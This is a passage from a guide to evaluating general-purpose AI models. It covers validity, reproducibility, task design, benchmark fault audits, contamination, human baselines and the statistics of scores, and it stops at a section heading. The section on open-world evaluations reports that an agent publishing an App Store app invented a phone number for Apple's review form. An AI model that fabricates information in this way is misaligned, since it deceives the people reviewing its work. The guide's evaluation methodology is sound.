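# How to evaluate general-purpose AI models well, from design to documentation

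## What a model evaluation is and what makes one good

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The term comes from the EU AI Act and covers the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. An evaluation measures what such a model can do or is likely to do. The evaluator sets the model tasks, or gives people access to it while they work, then records what happens and draws a conclusion. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research institution RAND and the European think tank Interface, separates capability (how a model could behave once people use it) from alignment (how it would behave). A model may be able to write a working cyberattack and still refuse nearly every request for one, so tests of capability and alignment can give very different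 results.

Providers, the organisations that develop models or place them on the market, rely on these results to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Regulators may also act on them. The quality of the measurement therefore affects decisions outside the laboratory.

### Kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. DualChem, a recent example from the company Scale AI, has 600 chemistry questions. Scale ran roughly 30 models on it, and the best reached about 67% accuracy, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

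An agent task gives the model a goal and tools and lets it act over many steps, for instance to find and fix a bug in a program. OpenAI points out that performance on such tasks depends on the model, the environment, and the software around the model. OpenAI calls this software the "harness"; another common name is "scaffold".

In red teaming, people or programs try to get round a model's safeguards or bring out harmful behaviour. A human uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without access to a model. Despite the name, some of these studies find no gain.

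These kinds overlap. A fixed set of agent tasks with automatic scoring is also a benchmark, and the example below is of this sort.

### An example: 200 tasks

Suppose an evaluator has 200 computer-based tasks in 40 families of five similar tasks. One family, for example, might involve repairing five different spreadsheets. The evaluator must decide whether a new model completes at least half of tasks like these, and whether it beats its predecessor. The new model completes 120 of the 200, or 60%.

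The score of 60% answers the first question only if the evaluator can show that the 200 tasks represent the wider class of computer work that "such tasks" refers to. For the comparison with the predecessor, both models must be given the same tasks and scored the same way, and even then a difference of a few tasks could be luck.

### Three qualities of a good evaluation

**Internal validity** is the extent to which a result is true of the test setting and does not come from flaws in the method. Such flaws are common. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which changing only the phrasing of benchmark questions substantially changed the results. They also cite a test on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, that gave noisy results over ten runs with the same wording and structure, so a single run could have given a misleading estimate of the model's ability.

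**External validity** is the extent to which a result holds outside the test setting. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, whose weights Meta released for anyone to download. Meta tested how readily the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users removing the safeguards through further training, which costs little. The result could therefore be accurate for the model as Meta released it but a poor measure of the real-world risk.

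A closely related property is **construct validity**, which is whether a test measures the construct (the ability or tendency) it claims to measure. For example, Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the DualChem team wanted to study, among other things, how much uplift a novice can get from a model. But DualChem's accuracy figure describes the model's answers, not whether a novice could understand and use a correct one. A human uplift study would test that more directly.

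Sources classify construct validity differently. Paskov and colleagues place it within external validity. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats the two as related but separate concepts. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union issued the guide in July 2026. The choice makes little practical difference, because either way an evaluator has to check both whether the tasks call on the intended ability and whether the test conditions resemble real use.

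**Reproducibility** means that repeating an evaluation with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results. The results need not be identical, since most models vary their answers from one attempt to the next. Paskov and colleagues accept that some types of evaluation cannot meet this standard (plausibly including a red-teaming session that depends on one expert's ingenuity), but they want evaluators to justify not meeting it.

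A result can have two of these qualities and lack the third. In the example of 200 tasks:

- *No internal validity.* The tasks and conditions match real office work, and a second team with the same files also counts 120 successes. But the scoring program has a bug and accepts an empty output file as a success, which happened 30 times. The model really completed 90 tasks, or 45%, and the answer to "at least half?" changes from yes to no.
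- *No external validity.* The scoring is sound and the count repeats, but every task comes with step-by-step instructions that an ordinary user would never write. The 60% is correct for the test and a poor guide to ordinary use.
- *No reproducibility.* Tasks and scoring are both good, but the evaluator reached the model through an online service and kept no record of the model version, the prompts or the scaffold. A month later the provider replaces the model. The 60% may well be right, and nobody can check it.

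Rerunning the evaluation with the same code repeats the scoring bug, so reproducibility is not evidence that a result is free of mistakes. It does make it possible for others to find them.

### Four stages of work

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) sorts evaluation practices into four stages. In **design**, the evaluator decides what to measure, which tasks to use and how many, and how to analyse the results. In **implementation**, they set up the test environment, the scaffold and the grader, which is the program, person or other model that scores answers. In **execution**, they run the evaluation, keep records and read the transcripts, which are the full records of what the model read, wrote and did. In **documentation**, they write the report and prepare the material others need to check it.

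Each quality needs work at every stage, and the table gives one leading practice for each combination.

| Stage | Internal validity | External validity | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Fix the number of tasks and the statistical test in advance | Define the ability or risk and have domain experts review the tasks | Prefer publicly available tools and interfaces |
| Implementation | Check the grader against human judgements on a sample | Give the model the tools and prompts that it would have in real use | Fix the versions of code, libraries and hardware |
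| Execution | Read transcripts for faults that changed the score | Run the test in more than one environment | Save inputs, outputs and random seeds |
| Documentation | Report the settings and the statistical uncertainty | Describe how the test differs from real conditions | Release data and code, through a secure channel if they are sensitive |

The order of the rows is simplified, because evaluators sometimes have to return to earlier stages. An evaluator who reads the transcripts and finds that eight of the 200 tasks refer to a missing file must return to implementation, repair the environment and run those tasks again. Early answers may also show that a scoring rubric overlooks a legitimate solution. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document any changes to the protocol (the full set of choices about tasks, prompts, settings,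 scoring and procedure), why they made them, and how the changes affected the results. Without this record, a reader cannot tell whether someone changed the protocol to fix a problem or because the score was disappointing.

### Where the scheme comes from, and which parts are binding

The grouping of these qualities is recent, although the concepts are much older. In a November 2024 working paper, Paskov and colleagues proposed four qualities, drawing on the evaluation literature and on standards in other sectors, such as EU chemicals regulation and international medical device standards. The fourth quality, portability, means that different organisations can run and assess the same evaluation on their own hardware without much extra engineering. Paskov and colleagues also warned that rigid standards could hold back such a fast-changing field, and proposed that a taskforce of independent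 researchers within the EU's institutions keep the standards up to date.

RAND's May 2025 compilation is organised around internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, but not portability. Some of its suggestions are specific to benchmarks or human uplift studies, and others apply to many types of evaluation. RAND describes the compilation as preliminary, and following it is voluntary.

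The three qualities gained official weight two months later in the final version of the *Code of Practice* (2025), dated 10 July, from the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models. Under Appendix 3.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories will ensure that model evaluations "are conducted with high scientific and technical rigour", which must ensure internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For internal validity, the glossary requires results to be "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting". It prescribes no fixed method, but lists large enough samples, repeated runs, inspection of outputs and many other practices as examples of how a signatory may show this quality. Portability has a small place in the Code, which counts the use of public interfaces, tools and technical standards among the signs of reproducibility.

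According to the rest of Appendix 3, evaluation teams need relevant expertise and adequate access to the model, computing power and time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. In most cases, signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators.

The AI Act is the only one of these texts that is law. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU market. Paskov and colleagues explain that the AI Office can demand information, request safety measures, have a model removed from the market and, in extreme cases, impose fines. The Code is voluntary. A provider may sign it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the AI Office states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that declines to sign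 must still meet its duties under Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

### How other documents divide the work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun a series of voluntary guidelines. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first public draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The draft came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

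A second draft from NIST, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has a wider scope. It gives organisations a method for assessing any AI system, from a simple statistical model to an agent, against their own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Comments closed on 6 October 2026, and anyone citing the draft should check whether NIST has replaced it.

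The International Network's published guide also has no legal force, and it explicitly builds on AI 800-2. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, has published an industry counterpart, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the first in a series.

| Text | Parts or stages | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Design; implementation; execution; documentation | A separate stage for analysis |
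| NIST, AI 800-2 | Objectives and choice of benchmarks; implementing and running; analysing and reporting | Every type of evaluation except automated benchmarks |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Objectives and choice of evaluations; implementing and running | Building new evaluations; interpreting results; agent tasks, red teaming, tests of tendencies and uplift studies |
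| NIST, TEVV-Athlon | Articulate and organize; define and construct; apply and measure; synthesize and interrogate | A standard list of tests |
| Frontier Model Forum | Design; implementation; interpretation; disclosure | Interpretation, in the first brief |

The early stages are similar in all five. They differ mainly on what happens between the end of the run and the report. The International Network excludes interpretation outright, and the Frontier Model Forum names it as a topic for its series but outlines practices only for the other three stages. RAND's scheme has no heading for analysis, so an evaluator has to remember to plan it during design and carry it out before documentation. This is a weakness for the evaluator with 120 successes out of 200, whose hardest decision is what to conclude from that result.

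TEVV-Athlon devotes the most space to that decision. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) writes that the framework's final stage, in which the organisation interprets the results for its own decisions, may be the most important one for compliance staff. He also reports that the draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. A provider that tunes a model to pass a known benchmark may raise the score without making the model better at the work the benchmark represents.

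The drafts also leave gaps between types of evaluation, which NIST has started to fill. In November 2026 it requested comments on its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" presumably stands for the "super intelligence" in the centre's new name. For now, an evaluator planning an uplift study has this draft and RAND's preliminary suggestions to work from, and the International Network refers its readers to RAND.

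## Design: deciding what to measure and choosing the tasks

Design begins with the use that someone will make of the result, and the choice of tasks comes fairly late. A workable order is:

1. Name the decision that the result will serve.
2. State the claim to test and the result that would change the decision.
3. Define the construct, its parts and what lies outside it.
4. For a risk, write down a scenario of harm and derive from it the abilities to test.
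5. Choose existing tasks or write new ones.
6. Have experts and people outside the team try the tasks.
7. Repair or discard the faulty ones.

Later steps can show that earlier ones need revision. For example, if two experts disagree about the right answer to a task, they may have understood the construct differently, in which case its definition needs more work.

### The decision and the claim

Suppose the evaluator with 200 tasks works for an insurance company. The company will hand routine office work to the new model only if the model can complete at least half of it alone, and it will drop the older model only if the new one does better. The evaluator needs tasks that match the office work in kind and proportion to check the first condition, and tasks on which the two models' scores can differ to check the second.

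The claim should name the exact system. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify it, including the version, settings, tools and any limit on queries or tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). The insurer's claim might then be that this version of the model, with a browser, a spreadsheet program and the company's shared files, completes at least half of the company's routine office tasks on the first attempt.

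The evaluator should also write down what the company will do after each possible result, including a score too close to 50% to be conclusive. If the company would do the same thing whatever the score, it has little reason to pay for the evaluation.

*Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, by Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for governments and AI developers, advises that when a decision depends on a threshold, people should argue about the threshold early. The company recommends thresholds that are convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat, and ones that experts reading the results would mostly agree on. Disagreement does more damage after the scores arrive than during design, because by then everyone knows which answer each threshold would give.

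### Defining the construct

"Routine office work" is still too vague to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends giving a precise operational definition, stating what it excludes, and measuring any sub-components separately. The insurer's evaluator could define it as carrying out, without help, a written request that a trained clerk would finish within two hours. The sub-components might be spreadsheet work, correspondence, web forms and moving records between programs. The definition would exclude phone calls and decisions on whether to pay a claim, so the 60% would not be evidence about either.

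Many published benchmarks fall short of this. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and screening by a language model reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 that introduced a benchmark and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

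About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the best known. Still, Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in nearly every paper, and modest disagreement between reviewers is unlikely to explain that.

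A good definition also helps the evaluator notice when a task tests something else. About a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which some models have trouble producing. A correct answer may then be marked wrong because of a missing bracket. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the format separately and allowing retries. They also discuss GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Its creators gave their model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count as failures of reasoning. Similarly, the insurer's evaluator could log the model in to an old records program if logging in is not part of the construct.

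### From a scenario of harm to tasks

When the construct concerns a risk, there may be no existing work to draw tasks from. Irregular starts with a threat model, a broad category such as "developers without a security background use a model to build attack tools", and narrows it to a risk scenario with particular people, targets and circumstances. In one example, a skilled developer who wants money uses a language model to write advanced ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminal groups.

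The evaluator next lists what the developer would have to do and picks the most important abilities. Irregular looks for abilities that much of the work depends on, that are the hardest part of it, or that would let the attacker operate on a much larger scale. For each ability, the evaluator sets a threshold, such as finding a certain number of the vulnerabilities on a known list, and collects tasks at that level and below it. The easier tasks show how fast models are approaching the threshold.

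Writing the scenario down lets an expert challenge its assumptions before anyone builds the tasks. For example, if the developer in the scenario sells the program but never attacks anyone, tasks about breaking into a company's network belong to a different scenario.

With this method, a low score on the abilities in one scenario does not rule out the harm, because most harms can come about by more than one route. Irregular accepts that listing every threat in advance is often impossible, and recommends starting with a few scenarios and refining them. Its advice comes from its own practice, and it offers no comparison with suites built in other ways.

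### Coverage and difficulty

Any set of tasks is a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks consisted entirely of material that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% partly relied on it. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Convenient material can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it does arithmetic with large numbers.

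The proportion of each kind of task also affects the result. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 200 tasks involve spreadsheets, and the model completes 80 of these but only 40 of the others, for the same total of 120, or 60%. If spreadsheets make up only a fifth of the company's real workload, the expected success rate there is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%, so the model would no longer be expected to complete at least half. The evaluator can prevent this error by listing a typical month's requests and drawing tasks from each kind in proportion. If the tasks already exist, the evaluator can instead weight the results by each kind's share of the workload, provided that the tasks include every important kind of work.

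An evaluator who uses existing benchmarks has less control over the tasks. The International Network advises reading the tasks by hand where possible, and recording whether each benchmark measures the construct directly, is only related to it, or predicts some later outcome. It also warns that deciding to automate scoring can shift the choice of construct towards whatever a machine can score. For example, an evaluator might test whether the model fills in a form correctly when the company cares more about whether it writes a tactful letter.

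Tasks so easy that two models always complete them, or so hard that both always fail, don't help to compare the models. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) tested six of the leading models of the time on a new set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. None solved more than 2%, so the scores could hardly distinguish the models, but the problems left plenty of room to measure later ones.

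The opposite problem is saturation, when scores are so high that they no longer distinguish the best models. The insurer's evaluator has to keep the easy tasks, because easy requests are part of the job and the evaluation estimates how much of the job the model can do. They could add a separate group of harder tasks to compare the model with the older one.

A score can also level off because the remaining tasks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the program's code, and must change the code to pass tests the model cannot see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems.

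### Finding faulty tasks

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features that the description did not mention.

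The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. The 82 problems found faulty are about 16% of the full set, and the audit gives no fault rate for the 362 problems it left out. The audit was also more likely to find tests that reject good solutions than tests that accept bad ones, because OpenAI reviewed only problems that o3 failed. Tests that accept bad solutions would mostly be found among the problems that o3 solved.

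OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later in 2026 audited that as well and withdrew its recommendation after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for detailed review. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to a task, and classed 249 as broken. The true share could be higher than 30%, because the other 445 tasks received no detailed review and may contain faults that the filter missed.

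The best pass rate on these 731 tasks had meanwhile climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even by the lower count of faults, only about 73% of the tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed some broken ones. This is partly because some tests check too little, which was the engineers' most common verdict for 9.4% of the tasks. A model might also have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original solution.

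FrontierMath was built more carefully. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and when Besiroglu and colleagues arranged second reviews of a random sample in 2024, about 1 in 20 problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The 2024 estimate was for an earlier version of the set, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but changes to the set seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. Problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve also take a long time to check.

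| Benchmark | Tasks in the set | How the audit chose tasks | Faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 that o3 often failed | About 82 (59.4% of the 138; 16% of the set) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 by agents and a researcher (27.4% of the set); 249 by engineers (34.1%) |
| FrontierMath, first version | 350 | AI-assisted review of the benchmark | 147 (42% of the set) |

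Expert review had not been enough in either of the older cases. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three engineers check each of 1,699 candidate problems in 2024 before it selected the 500. It now thinks the source material caused part of the trouble. Programmers wrote the original reports and tests while collaborating with one another, often over a long discussion, so the description alone may not contain everything the tests require.

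An evaluator therefore needs people to attempt the tasks as well as read them. In the insurer's case, a clerk from outside the team could work through each request with only the information the model will get. A second expert could then submit a correct solution that differs from the expected one, an unfinished solution and an empty file, to see which the grader accepts. A trial run with a strong model can expose further problems, as models' attempts did in both SWE-bench audits.

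That last check should cover successes as well as failures. Suppose a model passes 120 of 200 tasks, and the evaluator reviews only the 80 failures, finds 20 faulty tasks and discards them. The score rises from 60% to 67% (120 of 180). If the evaluator also reviewed the 120 successes and discarded 15 tasks whose checks accept unfinished work, the score would be 64% (105 of 165). Repairing faulty tasks is usually better than removing them, because the faults may cluster in one kind of work, and removing those tasks would change what the evaluation covers.

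### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues point out that developers can cause a similar problem in good faith by repeatedly improving their methods against a popular benchmark until the methods suit that benchmark in particular.

One way to detect contamination is to test whether a model can recite the material. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each SWE-bench Verified problem over 15 turns, varying its tactics. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so another model checked the cases that looked worst to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when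 given only its ID number.

This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. A model that recites nothing may still have learned from the material without memorising it word for word. GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI another clue by solving 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned an option called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description did not.

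Another check is to write new tasks of the same kind and compare scores on the two sets. Bean and colleagues cite work in which models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K. But the new tasks may be harder, and having people attempt both sets helps to show whether they are.

To reduce contamination, an evaluator can put a canary string, a unique piece of text, in every file so that developers can find the files and exclude them from training. This depends on developers actually filtering for it, and it fails if someone copies a task without the string. Other methods do more, each at some cost:

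- **Private sets.** Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. "Private" can still allow some access, though. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the original questions and owns them, and Besiroglu and colleagues state that it can see all the problems and all but 50 of the solutions. A provider also receives the questions whenever an evaluator tests a model through its online service. And outsiders cannot find errors in tasks that they cannot read.
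- **Fresh tasks.** A model cannot have memorised a task that someone wrote after its training ended. Writing tasks regularly is expensive, however, and each new set may differ in difficulty from the last, which makes scores hard to compare over time. Programs can generate new tasks cheaply, but mainly in fields where a program can also work out the answer.
- **Rewritten variants.** The evaluator changes the names, numbers or wording of existing tasks. This catches a model that has memorised exact answers. It does less against one that remembers the method, and a careless change can make the task easier or impossible.

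NIST is trying a stricter form of privacy, in which developers submit their models and do not receive the test questions. On 24 July 2026 it published the plan for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen. Organisations submit datasets that nobody else can obtain, each with a task to perform on the data. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and will publish the scores with measures of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

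The programme is still small, having begun with three tests and results from a single model. NIST chose the image-analysis tasks, which are for models that handle both pictures and text and cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in video. It plans to expand in four phases and hopes eventually to cover hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. For now, NIST cautions in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. Unseen data removes one source of error from a score, but the evaluator still has to show that the tasks represent the work in question.

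### Human baselines

An evaluator needs a human baseline, a measurement of how people perform on the same tasks, if the claim compares the model with people or the threshold refers to a human level of skill. A score of 60% alone doesn't show whether a clerk would have done better. The insurer doesn't need a baseline for its two stated questions. If it really wants to know whether the model does the work as well as its staff, it does need one, and "at least half" was the wrong threshold. A baseline would also reveal tasks that trained clerks regularly fail, which may be faulty.

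About a third of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues included a human baseline, fewer than claims about "superhuman" models might suggest. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025, *Position*) used a checklist to examine 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and models.

A fair comparison between a model and people needs participants from the relevant group. For the ransomware scenario above, that group is skilled developers, and a baseline from university students would be too low. The people and the model should get the same tasks, instructions and scoring, and comparable resources. If clerks may consult the company manual and the model may not, the result partly reflects access to the manual. Participants also need enough time and a reason to try hard. A handful of volunteers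 is rarely enough, because the baseline has statistical uncertainty, as does the model's score.

Some differences between the human test and the model's are unavoidable, and readers need to know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and give another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

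### Open-world evaluations

Even a benchmark with sound, fresh and representative tasks is limited by its format, because the tasks must be precise enough to score automatically and cheap enough to run in large numbers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can distort scores in both directions. Benchmarks can overstate ability because developers can train models on tasks that precise, and because test environments leave out many of the complications of real work. They can understate it when a capable agent runs out of a small budget or fails over something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors).

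Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations, in which an agent attempts one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers then study the record of its actions in detail. The boundary between these evaluations and benchmarks is loose. For example, Kapoor and colleagues count an experiment in which Claude agents built a C compiler (a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run) as an open-world evaluation, even though the agents worked in a closed environment.

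In their own first test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the program was the easy part, and ordinary coding benchmarks already cover such work. The agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and pass the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a phone number for the review form. This was visible in the log, but simply checking whether the app appeared in the store would have missed it.

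The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. The compiler cost about $20,000. Few evaluators can afford to repeat such tests hundreds of times, so they learn that an agent can do something but not how often it would. That may be enough for an early warning. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their result four weeks before making it public, and they advise app stores to prepare for large numbers of automated submissions.

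The main drawback is poor reproducibility. Another team cannot recreate the same App Store review, and a later agent may find an account of the first attempt online. Results can also vary more between runs than between two models, so the method is a poor way to rank models. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone. Kapoor and colleagues accept these drawbacks, and recommend that evaluators define the construct, do a trial run, monitor the agent as it works, record every intervention, release the logs and report what the test cost. If evaluators can run several attempts, they should also report the success rate.

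The insurer could use both methods. It still needs the 200 tasks to answer its two questions, since a few cases cannot show whether the success rate is above half or which model is better. It could also let the new model handle three or four real cases from the first email to the closed file, with a clerk watching. That might reveal a problem that none of the 200 tasks contains, such as a customer who replies a week later with the wrong document.

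## Design: how many tasks and trials, and the analysis plan

Once evaluators have a sound set of tasks, they have to decide how many to run, how many times to run each one, and how to analyze the results. These decisions depend on how much the score could vary by chance.

### The standard error of a score

The insurer's 200 tasks are a sample of its office work. If the evaluator had drawn a different 200, the model would probably not have completed exactly 120. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For *n* independent tasks, each scored as a success or a failure, and a success rate of *p*, the formula is:

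SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 120 successes in 200 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, here from 53.2% to 66.8%. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. Since this interval lies entirely above 50%, the evaluator might tell the company that the model can do at least half of the work.

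*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. The usual standard error formula holds only if the tasks are independent, and the insurer's tasks are not, because they come in families of five.

### Tasks that come in families

A model that can repair one spreadsheet can probably repair the other four in the family, so the fifth result adds less information than the first. The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this. At 0, one result in a family is no guide to the others, and at 1 all five always agree. For families of *m* tasks, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor known as the design effect:

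design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five tasks per family and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The standard error rises by a factor of √2.2, from 3.5 to 5.1 points, and the interval becomes 49.9% to 70.1%, so the evaluator can no longer claim "at least half" by this standard. The 200 tasks carry about as much information as 91 independent ones.

The correlation varies widely between benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured about 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem by changing details in a template. On SWE-bench Verified, where problems are grouped by software project, the correlation was about 0.04. The table applies these values to the insurer's 120 successes.

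| Within-family correlation | Design effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent tasks) | 1 | 3.5 points | 53.2–66.8% |
| 0.04 (as for SWE-bench projects) | 1.16 | 3.7 points | 52.7–67.3% |
| 0.3 (assumed for the insurer) | 2.2 | 5.1 points | 49.9–70.1% |
| 0.74 (as for mathematics templates) | 3.96 | 6.9 points | 46.5–73.5% |

The 0.74 comes from a single small mathematics model, and stronger models may behave differently.

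After the run, the evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error from the results instead of assuming a correlation. They subtract the overall score of 0.6 from each result, so a success counts as +0.4 and a failure as −0.6. They then add up the five values in each family, square each of the 40 totals, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by 200. A family with three successes adds nothing to the sum of squares because it matches the overall score, while a family with five successes adds 4 and a family with none adds 9. Miller found that accounting for clustering roughly tripled the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% for RACE-H, another reading test.

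Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of families of related tasks. Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from a few projects and built 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, which is a closely related method. The intervals contained the true value 82% of the time with four projects and 53% with two. With one project they never did, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ.

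Evaluators can instead take the correlation from earlier results on the same tasks. On SWE-bench, data from ten earlier systems predicted, to within 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary, provided that the tasks came from at least two projects. Individual systems varied more. The insurer's evaluator has to run the older model for the comparison anyway, so they could run it first and use its results to plan the rest.

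An evaluator who is still writing tasks can also narrow the interval by spreading them over more families. With the same correlation of 0.3, 200 tasks in 100 families of two would give an interval of 52.3% to 67.7%.

### Running each task more than once

A model may also succeed on a task in one trial and fail in the next. The variance of a single result, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, therefore has two parts. The between-task part, B, exists because some tasks are harder than others, and the within-task part, W, comes from luck on the same task. With *K* trials per task, and leaving families aside for the moment:

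SE = √( (B + W/K) / n )

If each part is 0.12, one trial per task gives a standard error of 3.5 points, as before. Five trials per task reduce W/K to 0.024 and the standard error to 2.7 points. More trials can't bring it below √(0.12 / 200), or 2.4 points, because repeating the same 200 tasks gives no information about other tasks.

Running 200 tasks five times each takes 1,000 trials. Running 1,000 independent tasks once each would take the same number of trials and give a standard error of 1.5 points. New tasks are therefore a better use of trials than repeats, although writing 800 more tasks takes expert time and repeats take only computing time.

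The evaluator must average each task's five trials before calculating anything else. Miller warns against pooling all the trials as if they were independent results. Here, pooling would produce the same 1.5 points as adding 800 new tasks, even though no tasks had been added.

Correlation between tasks in the same family limits the benefit further. If that correlation is 0.3, then 0.072 of the total variance of 0.24 lies between families. Five trials per task then lower the standard error only from 5.1 to 4.6 points. If the score stays at 60%, the interval is 50.9% to 69.1%, and its lower end is just above the threshold. Doubling the number of families to 80, with one trial per task, would take only 400 trials and give an interval of 52.9% to 67.1%.

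Miller advises against reducing luck by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can turn luck within tasks into differences between tasks, which repetition cannot reduce. For example, suppose that at the normal setting a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it may always get the first right and the second wrong.

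### These tasks or all such tasks

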